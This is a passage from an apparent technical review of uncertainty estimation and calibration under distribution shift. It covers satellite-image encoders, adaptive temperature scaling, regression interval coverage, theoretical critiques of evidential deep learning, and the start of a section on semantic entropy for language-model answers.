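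Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar test on satellite and aerial images. They trained only a linear classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They tested on four classification datasets, adding simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

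On clean images the two kinds of pretraining gave almost the same accuracy and ECE. At the middle cloud severity, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and most of the encoders became severely overconfident:

| Pretraining | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

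The temperature was set using 400 clean images, so it carried no information about clouds. Ensembles of five removed some of the error at this severity, but most of it remained. For one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the middle severity and raised it by 0.027 at the highest. The ensemble members shared one frozen encoder and differed only in the linear layer, so this was not a test of full deep ensembles. In 2019, methods that put randomness only in the last layer also did poorly under shift.

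Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE on images with heavy cloud, at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lowering confidence on every image could produce much the same pattern, so it is unclear how much the Gaussian process responded to the clouds.

Clean test data were almost no help in choosing an encoder for cloudy images. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again at the middle cloud severity. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the study by Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, the best model families on clean images usually stayed best under shift. The difference may be because Lehmann's encoders were nearly tied on clean images and the clouds reduced accuracy far more than Minderer's shifts did.

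Confidence also became less useful for identifying mistakes. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions normally raises the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew. As a group, encoders pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than the others under every type and severity of corruption. Their features changed less when the image deteriorated, which may have kept their confidence high. But Panopticon, whose features were equally stable, was the least overconfident encoder. The two groups also differ in architecture and size.

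### Recalibration designed for shift

*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) traces the failure of ordinary recalibration to the share of wrong answers in the held-out data. Wrong answers contribute most of the NLL, so fitting on a set with more of them gives a higher temperature. Shifted data usually contain more errors than the clean data used for fitting, so the fitted temperature is too low for them.

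Their method builds an artificially difficult held-out set from the clean one:

1. Fit a temperature $T_{\text{easy}}$ on the ordinary held-out data.
2. Discard most of the correctly classified examples, until there are ten wrong answers for every right one, and fit $T_{\text{hard}}$ on what is left.
3. Collect unlabelled inputs from the new setting and divide the network's average confidence on them by its average confidence on the ordinary held-out data. Call the result $a$.
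4. Use the temperature given by

$$\frac1T = \frac{a}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-a}{T_{\text{hard}}}$$

Suppose the two temperatures are 1.25 and 3.33, and average confidence is 0.80 on the held-out data and 0.60 on the new inputs. Then $a$ is 0.75 and the temperature is about 1.48. If confidence had not fallen, $a$ would be 1 and the temperature would stay at 1.25.

For a 152-layer ResNet, the ECE values were:

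| Test images | No correction | Temperature scaling | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Art and cartoons | 0.179 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| Sketches | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.104 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.509 | 0.426 | 0.381 |

Most of the improvement on ImageNet-V2 came from ordinary temperature scaling, while the adaptive step contributed more on art and sketches. Zou and colleagues also applied the idea to a more flexible correction based on smooth curves. On ImageNet images with the strongest corruption, this correction gave a 50-layer ResNet an ECE of 0.048, compared with 0.088 for an ensemble. These figures measure only calibration, and an ensemble usually improves accuracy as well.

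The method needs no labels from the new setting, but it depends on confidence falling when the task gets harder. If a network stays confident while its accuracy drops sharply, $a$ stays near 1 and little changes. Zou and colleagues give adversarial attacks as a likely example of this, and the overconfident satellite encoders could be another.

An older alternative does not require unlabelled inputs. It adds random noise to the held-out images before fitting the correction, so the amount of noise is a guess at how difficult the new data will be. In tests by Zou and colleagues, this lowered ECE on sketches from 0.196 to 0.080, but raised it from 0.018 to 0.082 on an easier version of ImageNet-V2, because the noisy images were much harder than the new ones.

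Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, change the training instead and use no data from the new setting. They remove fine detail from a share of the training images, much as strong JPEG compression does, so that the network relies more on shapes. This filtering alone made the network underconfident on clean images, with an ECE of 0.115 on CIFAR-10.

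They therefore compute two gradients at each training step. One, $g$, comes from the classification loss on the mixture of filtered and original images. The other, $c$, comes from a calibration loss on the original images only. If the two conflict, meaning that $g \cdot c < 0$, the update uses

$$g - \frac{g \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\,c$$

For $g = (3,-1)$ and $c = (0,1)$, the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. The correction removes only the part that would have worsened calibration. The guarantee against worsening calibration holds only for small steps and for the training images. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the full method had an ECE of 0.007 on clean images and 0.068 on corrupted ones. Filtering alone had an ECE of 0.098 on corrupted images.

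In a broader comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with another network, the method had an ECE of 0.090, against 0.235 for ordinary training and 0.110 for AugMix, which trains on randomly altered images. After temperature scaling, AugMix had the lower ECE, 0.085 against 0.099. On tissue images from new hospitals, the method had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.122 for ordinary training. But Mixup, an older technique that trains on blends of two images, did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.026.

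Zhang and colleagues' method needs no data from the new setting, but they assume that shifts mainly alter fine detail. This assumption fits noise and some differences between cameras. It fits less well when the shift changes which objects appear or how common they are.

In their results, plain temperature scaling also cut the ECE of an ordinarily trained network from 0.419 to 0.057 on satellite photographs from new regions. Ordinary recalibration can evidently still remove most of the calibration error when a network starts out severely overconfident.

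### Regression under real shifts

The 2019 study covered only classification. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced two large regression tasks with real shifts, one on weather and one on traffic. Its third task, translation, involves free text.

The weather task is to predict air temperature from 123 measurements and forecasts. The training data cover September 2018 to early April 2019 in tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted test data come from snowy and polar climates between May and July 2019. The baseline was an ensemble of ten gradient-boosted tree models, rather than neural networks, that predicted a mean and a variance. Its root mean squared error rose from 1.52 °C on unshifted data to 2.37 °C on shifted data.

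Disagreement between the ensemble members' means separated shifted from familiar data better than the ensemble's total variance did, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.66. The total variance was better at finding predictions with large errors, because it also includes noise in the data, which is another source of error.

In the traffic task, a model is given five seconds of a driving scene and predicts where the vehicles will go over the next five. The training data came from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test data came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included rain and snow. For an ensemble of five neural networks, the confidence-weighted distance between predicted and actual paths was about a quarter higher on the shifted data. But the ensemble's uncertainty separated shifted scenes from familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.52, barely better than chance. Malinin and colleagues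 suggest that traffic is so unpredictable everywhere that aleatoric uncertainty masks the effect of a new city. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) proposes a gradient-based detector for this problem and tests it on the same driving data, but it also reports AUROC for detection and does not measure calibration.

Malinin and colleagues mainly scored models by replacing the most uncertain predictions with the true answers and measuring how fast the average error fell. This score depends on the models' accuracy and on how well their uncertainties rank predictions by error. It does not measure whether intervals are wide enough, because doubling every stated variance would leave it unchanged.

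In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) added a calibration measure for the weather models. They grouped predictions by estimated variance, then divided the gap between actual and estimated error by the estimated error. This ratio averaged 1.08 for the ensemble and 3.55 for a single model. It can exceed 1 only if the actual error is more than twice the estimated error, so both were badly overconfident on at least part of the data.

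Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested interval coverage directly. They assembled eight datasets of small images, each with one number to predict and between 6,592 and 20,614 training images. All methods used a 34-layer ResNet. The main five were split conformal prediction, quantile regression, a network with a variance output, and ensembles of five networks with and without that output. They adjusted every method's intervals on held-out data to cover exactly 90% there, then measured coverage on the test set:

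| Number to predict | Change from training to test | Test coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in a synthetic image | None | About 90%, all methods |
| Cells in a synthetic image | Counts of 50–150, then 1–200 | About 59%, ensemble with variance output |
| Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted heart, then filled heart | 60–80% |
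| Size of a skin lesion | Austria, then Australia | At most about 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals | 55–70%, most methods |
| Area of buildings in aerial images | US cities, then rural Europe | At most about 81% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the real datasets. Conformal prediction also fell short, because its guarantee does not hold under shift. Each time Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of cell counts, coverage fell further.

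Coverage for cell counts averaged 59%, but it was probably much lower outside the training range. If the test counts are spread evenly from 1 to 200, about half lie within that range. If coverage was still 90% there, it was only about 27% outside it. Reweighting the held-out errors could not fix this because the held-out set contained no images with more than 150 cells.

Ensembles performed best overall, so their advantage in classification partly carries over to regression. They also gave shorter intervals than the corresponding single networks, always for some types and usually for others. But their intervals still missed the true value far more often than stated.

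Gustafsson and colleagues also tried withholding predictions for unfamiliar images. They measured how close an image's features were to those of the training images, and set the threshold so that 95% of held-out images would pass. This worked well compared with the other methods, but on many datasets the intervals for the images that passed still covered too few outcomes.

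## What evidential networks learn, 2022 to 2026

Deciding when to withhold a prediction requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Evidential networks are designed to output this measure directly, as the spread of a second-order distribution. From 2022 on, several groups showed that the spread does not reflect epistemic uncertainty when the networks are trained with the common losses.

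*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains that a label is a random draw from the true class probabilities, so enough labels reveal those probabilities. To learn a second-order distribution (a distribution over class probabilities) in the same way, a network would need draws from that distribution, such as (0.7, 0.3) for one example and (0.6, 0.4) for the next. Such data can't exist, because each input has only one set of true class probabilities. The second-order distribution is supposed to describe the learner's knowledge, which labels don't record.

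### No score for honest ignorance

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss rewards an honest second-order distribution the way proper scoring rules reward true probabilities.

A short calculation shows why none can do so fully. Let $L(Q,k)$ be the loss for reporting the second-order distribution $Q$ when the label turns out to be $k$. The loss that a learner should expect is

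$$\sum_k \bar p_k\,L(Q,k)$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ under the learner's actual belief. Only the average matters. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin both have an average of 0.5, so they expect the same loss from any given report. Whatever report is best for one is also best for the other, and no loss can make honesty the only best choice for both. The same argument works for regression, with an averaged density in place of the averaged probabilities.

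Weaker rules do exist, under which no report scores better than an honest one but others can score as well. An example is the Brier score of the average prediction, which is the same whatever spread is reported around that average. One case of the 2023 theorem for classification seems too strong. It excludes even these weaker rules if the loss is continuous and falls exactly when the average probability of the observed label rises, but with two classes the Brier score of the average prediction meets both conditions. The result that matters for evidential networks, that no loss makes the honest spread the only best report, doesn't depend on this case.

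### Point masses and a faulty proof

In their 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a second-order loss. The uncertainty of the best-fitting distribution should fall, on average, as the number of examples grows, and with unlimited data the distribution should shrink to a point at the true probabilities.

A loss that simply averages an ordinary score over the second-order distribution fails the first requirement. Suppose a coin lands heads in three of four tosses. A two-class Dirichlet with parameters (3, 1) has an average Brier score of 0.45 on these tosses. Parameters of (3000, 1000) also predict 75% heads but have a better score, 0.375. The score keeps improving as the parameters grow in the same ratio, so the best fit is a point mass at 75%, which represents complete certainty about the probability of heads after four tosses.

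Evidential losses therefore add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the flat distribution. One theorem in the 2022 paper shows that when $\lambda$ is large, the distribution does not shrink to the true probabilities even with unlimited data. Another covers small $\lambda$, where the best fit is supposedly still a point mass.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that both proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0, when it is minus infinity. A point mass is therefore infinitely far from the flat distribution in KL divergence, and any positive penalty rules it out. The theorem about small weights is false, and the conclusion about large weights holds for every positive weight.

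The simulations in the 2022 paper also need careful interpretation. For a fair coin and $\lambda=10$, the fitted distribution appeared to learn, with its entropy falling from 9.96 bits after 10 tosses to 4.87 bits after 100,000 (the flat distribution has 9.97). But the entropy was 6.53 bits both for 100 tosses with $\lambda=0.1$ and for 10,000 tosses with $\lambda=10$. This is the pattern one would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset, so that its influence faded as data accumulated. Evidential networks apply the penalty to every example, so its influence does not fade with more data.

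### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen and colleagues worked out exactly what the penalised loss asks for. Take an input with true class probabilities $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, and let $q$ be the second-order distribution that the network outputs. With the logarithmic score, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\Bigl[-\sum_k \eta_k \ln p_k\Bigr] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

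The flat Dirichlet has a constant density, so the KL term equals $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(p)]$ plus a constant. Dividing everything by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\Bigl[\ln q(p) - \ln \prod_k p_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}\Bigr] + \text{constant}$$

Apart from a normalising factor, the product is the density of another Dirichlet distribution. The expression is therefore the KL divergence from $q$ to that Dirichlet, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are equal:

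$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k = K + \frac1\lambda$$

The number of training examples does not appear. With 10 classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the parameters sum to 110 whether the network has seen a thousand examples or a million. For a class with a true probability of 0.9, the best output depends on the penalty weight as follows:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Sum of parameters | Predicted probability | Standard deviation |
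|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.827 | 0.036 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.892 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.899 | 0.003 |

The standard deviation is supposed to express epistemic uncertainty, but the choice of $\lambda$ determines it. The penalty also pulls the predicted class probabilities toward equal values, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty depends on $\lambda$ as well.

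The formula applies to Posterior Networks and to the 2019 version of Prior Networks on familiar inputs. In the earlier example of images labelled 1 half the time and 2 half the time, the formula gives the effective target of (51, 51, 1) when $\lambda=0.01$. The loss for Posterior Networks pulls their evidence toward the same fixed total however large the training set is, even though they multiply a density by the number of training examples.

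Shen and colleagues show that the target is again fixed for the Brier-score loss of Sensoy and colleagues, though it is no longer a Dirichlet. They analyse a version of the loss that penalises all evidence, whereas the original exempts evidence for the correct class. The exemption doesn't solve the problem, because when an input has only one possible label, evidence for that label is not penalised and the loss keeps falling as the evidence grows without limit.

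The problem extends to any loss that averages terms that each compare one output with one label, if the terms stay the same as data are added. The best output for an input then depends only on that input's class probabilities. Bengs and colleagues considered lowering $\lambda$ as the dataset grows, but noted that the uncertainty would then come from an outside schedule. The uncertainty would also be the same for common and rare inputs, because $S$ does not depend on how often similar inputs occurred in training.

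All this describes the best possible output, which a real network may not reach, so Shen and colleagues trained several evidential networks on samples of increasing size and measured mutual information on held-out data. On both real images and simulated points, test accuracy rose with sample size while average mutual information stayed almost constant. Average mutual information would therefore not help a laboratory decide when to stop collecting data.

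### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

If the spread does not measure missing knowledge, the good results of evidential networks on unfamiliar images need another explanation. Shen and colleagues compare the networks to energy-based detectors, which compute an input's energy from a classifier's unnormalised outputs. For an evidential network, the corresponding energy is $-\ln S$. With 10 classes and $\lambda=0.01$, a familiar input should have an energy of about −4.7 and an input with no evidence has an energy of −2.3, so a threshold between these values separates them. Energy-based detectors learn the same kind of gap, but they are not presented as measuring epistemic uncertainty.

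Two experiments support this reading. In one, Shen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 and tested detection on four sets of unfamiliar images. Smaller values gave a better average AUROC. A smaller $\lambda$ raises the target for familiar inputs, which widens the intended gap but does not bring the uncertainty closer to a true value.

They also replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared error between $\ln\alpha_k$ and the logarithm of its label-based target. On simulated clusters, the uncertainty maps barely changed, so the Dirichlet derivation contributed little. Training on unfamiliar examples and adding density models mattered more there, because with neither, the network could not distinguish the clusters from the empty regions. But on real images, neither addition brought a clear advantage. The density models worked poorly even with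 a moderate number of features, and the results of training on unfamiliar examples depended on the network's architecture.

### One likelihood, many splits

Deep Evidential Regression has a different flaw, which Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found in its likelihood. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the likelihood is a t-distribution with only three parameters: its centre $\gamma$, its degrees of freedom $2\alpha$ and its squared scale $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. If $\nu$ falls, a matching change in $\beta$ keeps the likelihood exactly the same. For $\alpha=2$ and a squared scale of 9, some of the possibilities are:

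| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.36 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 18 |

The data can determine the total variance but not how it splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts, which is what the method was meant to estimate. The penalty on evidence does not help, because it is always lower for smaller $\nu$. Fully minimising the loss would drive $\nu$ to zero and make all the variance epistemic, whatever the data.

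Meinert and colleagues repeated the original paper's cubic-curve experiment 50 times. They drew 1,000 points between −4 and 4 and added noise with a standard deviation of 3. The width of the fitted t-distribution was close to 3, so the network had learned roughly how far the points scatter. But its estimate of the aleatoric standard deviation peaked at only about 0.7, which is a variance of about 0.5. With $\alpha$ near 2, as in these runs, the total predicted variance is about 18. That leaves about 17.5 as epistemic variance, even though the region is full of data.

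Even so, the epistemic estimate was higher still outside the range of the data. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the speed of training. The penalty lowers $\nu$ in proportion to the current error, so $\nu$ falls fastest where the network fits slowly. Errors in the first few passes largely determine how small $\nu$ becomes, because the penalty's effect weakens as the fit improves. The link between $\nu$ and $\beta$ in the likelihood also slows the decrease, which keeps $\nu$ from collapsing before training ends. The final value of $\nu$ therefore partly reflects how hard each region was to fit. Differences in the estimated variance between inputs can be informative, but the variance itself has no standard statistical meaning.

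Meinert and colleagues also went back to the depth-estimation task, where the supposed epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same as the width of the t-distribution. An ordinary network with a mean and a variance output behaved similarly. As it trained from 26,000 to 45,000 steps, its predicted standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating outdoor scenes from indoor ones. This suggests that the evidential method's success on outdoor scenes did not require a second-order distribution. Meinert and colleagues proposed new formulas for the two uncertainties and a modified loss, but acknowledged that these do not solve the underlying problem.

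### Comparison with retrained networks

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a reference for what the spread should be, computable in simulations. They draw many training sets of the same size from the true data distribution, train an ordinary network on each, and collect the networks' predictions for a given input. The distribution of these predictions shows how much the answer depends on which examples were in the training set.

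For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the reference has a standard deviation of 0.046 after 100 tosses and 0.0046 after 10,000. An evidential loss with $\lambda=0.01$ is minimized at parameters (71, 31), which give a standard deviation of 0.045. This matches the reference at 100 tosses by coincidence and is ten times too wide at 10,000.

Jürgens and colleagues tested two-class networks on data with a single input feature. As the feature increased, the probability of one class rose smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9 and then fell back to 0.5. They estimated the reference by drawing 100 training sets, and they used set sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. An evidential network without a penalty had extremely narrow 95% bands around its predictions, close to a point mass. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.01$, the bands were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, most of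 all where there were no training data. None of the penalty weights they tried, from 0 to 0.5, brought the outputs close to the reference.

They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, using the logarithmic score of the average prediction as the loss, with no penalty. The Dirichlet parameters varied widely between runs because (7, 3) and (700, 300) give the same average prediction and therefore the same loss. Adding a penalty reduced the variation by fixing what they call an uncertainty budget, the total uncertainty over the training points, which depends on $\lambda$ rather than the data.

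Their theorem for penalised losses shows only that, for any source of data, there are some $\lambda$ and some input for which the output differs from the reference. It does not rule out that a well-chosen $\lambda$ might work. The formula from Shen and colleagues largely does, since one fixed total cannot suit both densely and thinly sampled regions. The reference is also not a ground truth, because it depends on the type of network, the loss and the training procedure, and its spread leaves out any error that all the retrained networks share.

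### Ranking without measuring

One reply to these results is that many applications only need to rank predictions by uncertainty. A hospital that sends the most doubtful 5% of scans to a radiologist needs to know which scans those are, but not the exact variance of each prediction. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this explains the strong results on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Meinert and colleagues consider evidential regression a valuable heuristic when high uncertainty only triggers human review.

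This defence is consistent with the proofs but narrows the claim, and the usefulness of the ranking has to be tested empirically. At the optimum of the penalised loss, every familiar input has the same total evidence, so differences in that total must come from imperfect training or from how the network extrapolates. These differences may be useful, but the theory does not guarantee that they will be on a new kind of data.

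### Learning from many networks

Distillation addresses the problem identified by the proofs more directly, because it supplies the missing training data. One first trains many ordinary networks, then trains a single evidential network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits their predictions for each input. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales proposed this for ensembles in 2020. If five networks give a class probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, a Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has parameters of about (36, 15). If they give 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the mean is still 0.7, but the parameters are about (2.1, 0.9), which represent far less evidence.

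The argument against second-order scoring rules covers losses that compare a second-order distribution with a label. Shen and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to distillation, which compares the output with a sample of predictive distributions. If the original networks agree more as data accumulate, the distilled uncertainty can fall too.

Shen and colleagues added a version that trains 100 networks, each on a different random 80% of the training data. They compared it with distilled ensembles, distilled dropout and six ordinary evidential methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The distilled ensembles and the new version were best at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong predictions, most clearly on CIFAR-100. Unlike the ordinary methods, the new version also became less uncertain as the training set grew.

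The distilled network still needs only one pass per prediction, but it requires training the 100 networks first, and its uncertainty estimates can be no better than theirs. An ordinary ensemble captures little of how predictions would vary with different training data. Training each network on a different 80% subset corrects this only partly, because any two subsets share most of their examples. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such subsets is half of what it would be across new datasets of the full size. Distillation therefore gives the spread a real meaning but doesn't guarantee that its size is right.

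### Revised losses and a Bayesian reading

Most other revisions keep the single network and change the loss. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews three from 2023 and describes each as a different choice of prior or update. R-EDL relaxes the rule that each class starts with a count of one before any evidence is added. With 10 classes and evidence of 20, all for one class, the usual rule gives that class a probability of $21/30=0.70$, with an uncertainty of $10/30=0.33$. If the prior counts add up to 2 instead of 10, the probability is 0.92 and the uncertainty is 0.09. I-EDL restrains the growth of evidence using Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters. RED encourages more evidence for correctly classified examples so that their evidence does not get stuck at zero.

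These changes can improve benchmark scores, but they do not fix the problem that the proofs identify. Changing the prior counts changes the constant in the fixed total, but the total still doesn't depend on the amount of data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact formula does not cover the Fisher-information loss, but that method still uses a single network and does not account for how its weights might have differed. In their tests, it did not perform notably better than the other methods.

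Liu and colleagues then interpret the whole approach as generalised Bayesian inference, in which each label adds $1/\lambda$ counts to a prior instead of one. Their own method lets the prior counts shrink as evidence grows and adjusts $\lambda$ during training according to the evidence so far. It drops the special treatment of correct classes. They compare it with earlier methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, using the evidence-based uncertainty as the score:

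| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Original evidential network | R-EDL | Generalised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Japanese characters | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.791 | 0.850 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.842 | 0.877 | 0.854 |

The largest gain was on house numbers, but the standard deviation of the score between runs there was 0.060, compared with 0.012 for R-EDL. R-EDL did better on clothing and CIFAR-100.

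Liu and colleagues agree with the critics that the uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. They call it distributional uncertainty, the spread of the Dirichlet for one fixed set of weights, and distinguish it from uncertainty about the weights. In their tests it closely followed the mutual information and variance of the same Dirichlet, while an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty behaved differently on corrupted images. The match is weak evidence, because all three quantities depend mainly on $S$. For large $S$, the mutual information is approximately $(K-1)/(2S)$. Their Bayesian reading clarifies what the networks compute, and they settle the dispute mostly by giving up the claim that the critics attacked.

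### Testing epistemic calibration

The reference distribution used by Jürgens and colleagues requires fresh training sets from a known source, which are rarely available outside simulations. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for two-class problems that needs only labelled test data. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs to which it gives the same second-order distribution, the share of positive cases equals the mean of that distribution.

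This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a distribution over the probability of disease. Every distribution has a mean of 0.7, but 100 are narrow and 100 are wide. If 80 patients in the narrow group and 60 in the wide group have the disease, the overall rate is 70% and ordinary calibration looks perfect. The new test checks the groups separately and detects an error in both.

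Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance, requiring the reported variance to equal the average squared distance between the sampled predictions and the observed frequency. For a distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$ and an observed frequency $r$, that average is $v+(m-r)^2$. Subtracting the reported variance leaves $(m-r)^2$, so the variance cancels out. If the frequency is 0.7, Dirichlet parameters of (7, 3) and (700, 300) both meet the condition, though the second pair represents a hundred times as much evidence.

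Hoarau compared several methods on CIFAR-10, converted into ten two-class problems with fewer features. Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which removes random weights instead of units, did well, and random forests did worst of the methods the test was designed for. Dropout's good result is consistent with the algebra, because an untuned dropout rate can leave a spread that does not shrink with more data, and the test would not detect this.

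Evidential networks could pass the test for the same reason, though the comparison didn't include any. With two classes, $\lambda=0.01$ and a true probability of 0.7, the best evidential output has a mean of 0.696, which gives an error of about 0.00002. A smaller $\lambda$ would reduce the error further and could make the spread arbitrarily narrow. The test can detect predictions whose accuracy depends on the stated spread, but not whether that spread reflects how much the network has learned.

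## Why these methods do not carry over directly to free text, 2021 to 2026

Temperature scaling, evidential networks and ensemble averages all need a fixed list of labels, or at least a single number to predict, and a language model that generates free text has neither. More computing power would ease some of the resulting problems. Others would remain even with unlimited computing, because they concern what counts as one answer and who decides whether it is correct.

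### Probability, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the question and the tokens written so far, the network outputs one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each step is therefore ordinary classification. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product over its tokens:

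$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, x)$$

Suppose the model gives "It's" a probability of 0.3 as the first token, "Canberra" 0.9 as the second, and a marker that ends the answer 0.93 as the third. The answer "It's Canberra" then has a probability of about 0.25.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible strings of ten tokens, so nobody can list the predictive distribution, although sampling from it is easy. Longer answers also get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and an answer of 30 tokens has 0.04. A common correction is to average the log-probability over the tokens, which treats the two answers as equally certain. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this correction has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

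### Multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers

The older tools apply unchanged when the model must answer with a single token from a short list. If a question offers four options and the reply must be A, B, C or D, the probabilities of those four tokens form an ordinary predictive distribution. One can compute its ECE or Brier score, fit a temperature to it or average it over several models. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), there is strong evidence that base models, trained only to predict the next token, are typically well calibrated at the token level.

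Further training can worsen this calibration, as it can in image classifiers. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the ECE reached its lowest value early and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally. A ResNet and a vision transformer behaved the same way on small photographs. As a remedy, they keep a frozen copy of the early model and penalise later predictions that move away from the copy's. Earlier work on image classifiers suggests that fitting a temperature after training would also remove much of the increase in ECE.

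A good result on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence about answers in free text, because the list of options supplies part of the answer. For example, a model that would write "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may still pick "Canberra" from a list.

### Many wordings, one meaning

Suppose a language model gives these probabilities to four answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

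| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 |
| It's Canberra | 0.25 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 0.20 |

The entropy over the four strings is 1.99 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four outcomes. But three of the strings mean the same thing. The model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, and the entropy over these two meanings is only 0.72 bits. The other 1.3 bits come from differences in wording that don't change the answer. These differences also lower the measured confidence, since the most likely string has a probability of 0.30 and the most likely meaning 0.80.

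Kuhn and colleagues point out that most machine learning tasks have mutually exclusive outputs. An image in class 17 is not also in class 29, whereas a sentence usually means the same as many other sentences. They define the probability of a meaning $c$ as the sum over all the strings that express it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Differences in wording also distort comparisons between models. If one network in an ensemble of two always writes "Canberra" and the other always writes "It's Canberra", the mutual information between the choice of network and the output is one bit over strings and zero over meanings. An estimate computed over strings would therefore show high epistemic uncertainty even though both networks give the same answer.

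### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model, typically ten.
2. Compare the answers in pairs with a second language model. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other, given the question.
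3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals.

A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples instead of token probabilities. If seven of ten answers say Canberra and three say Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits.

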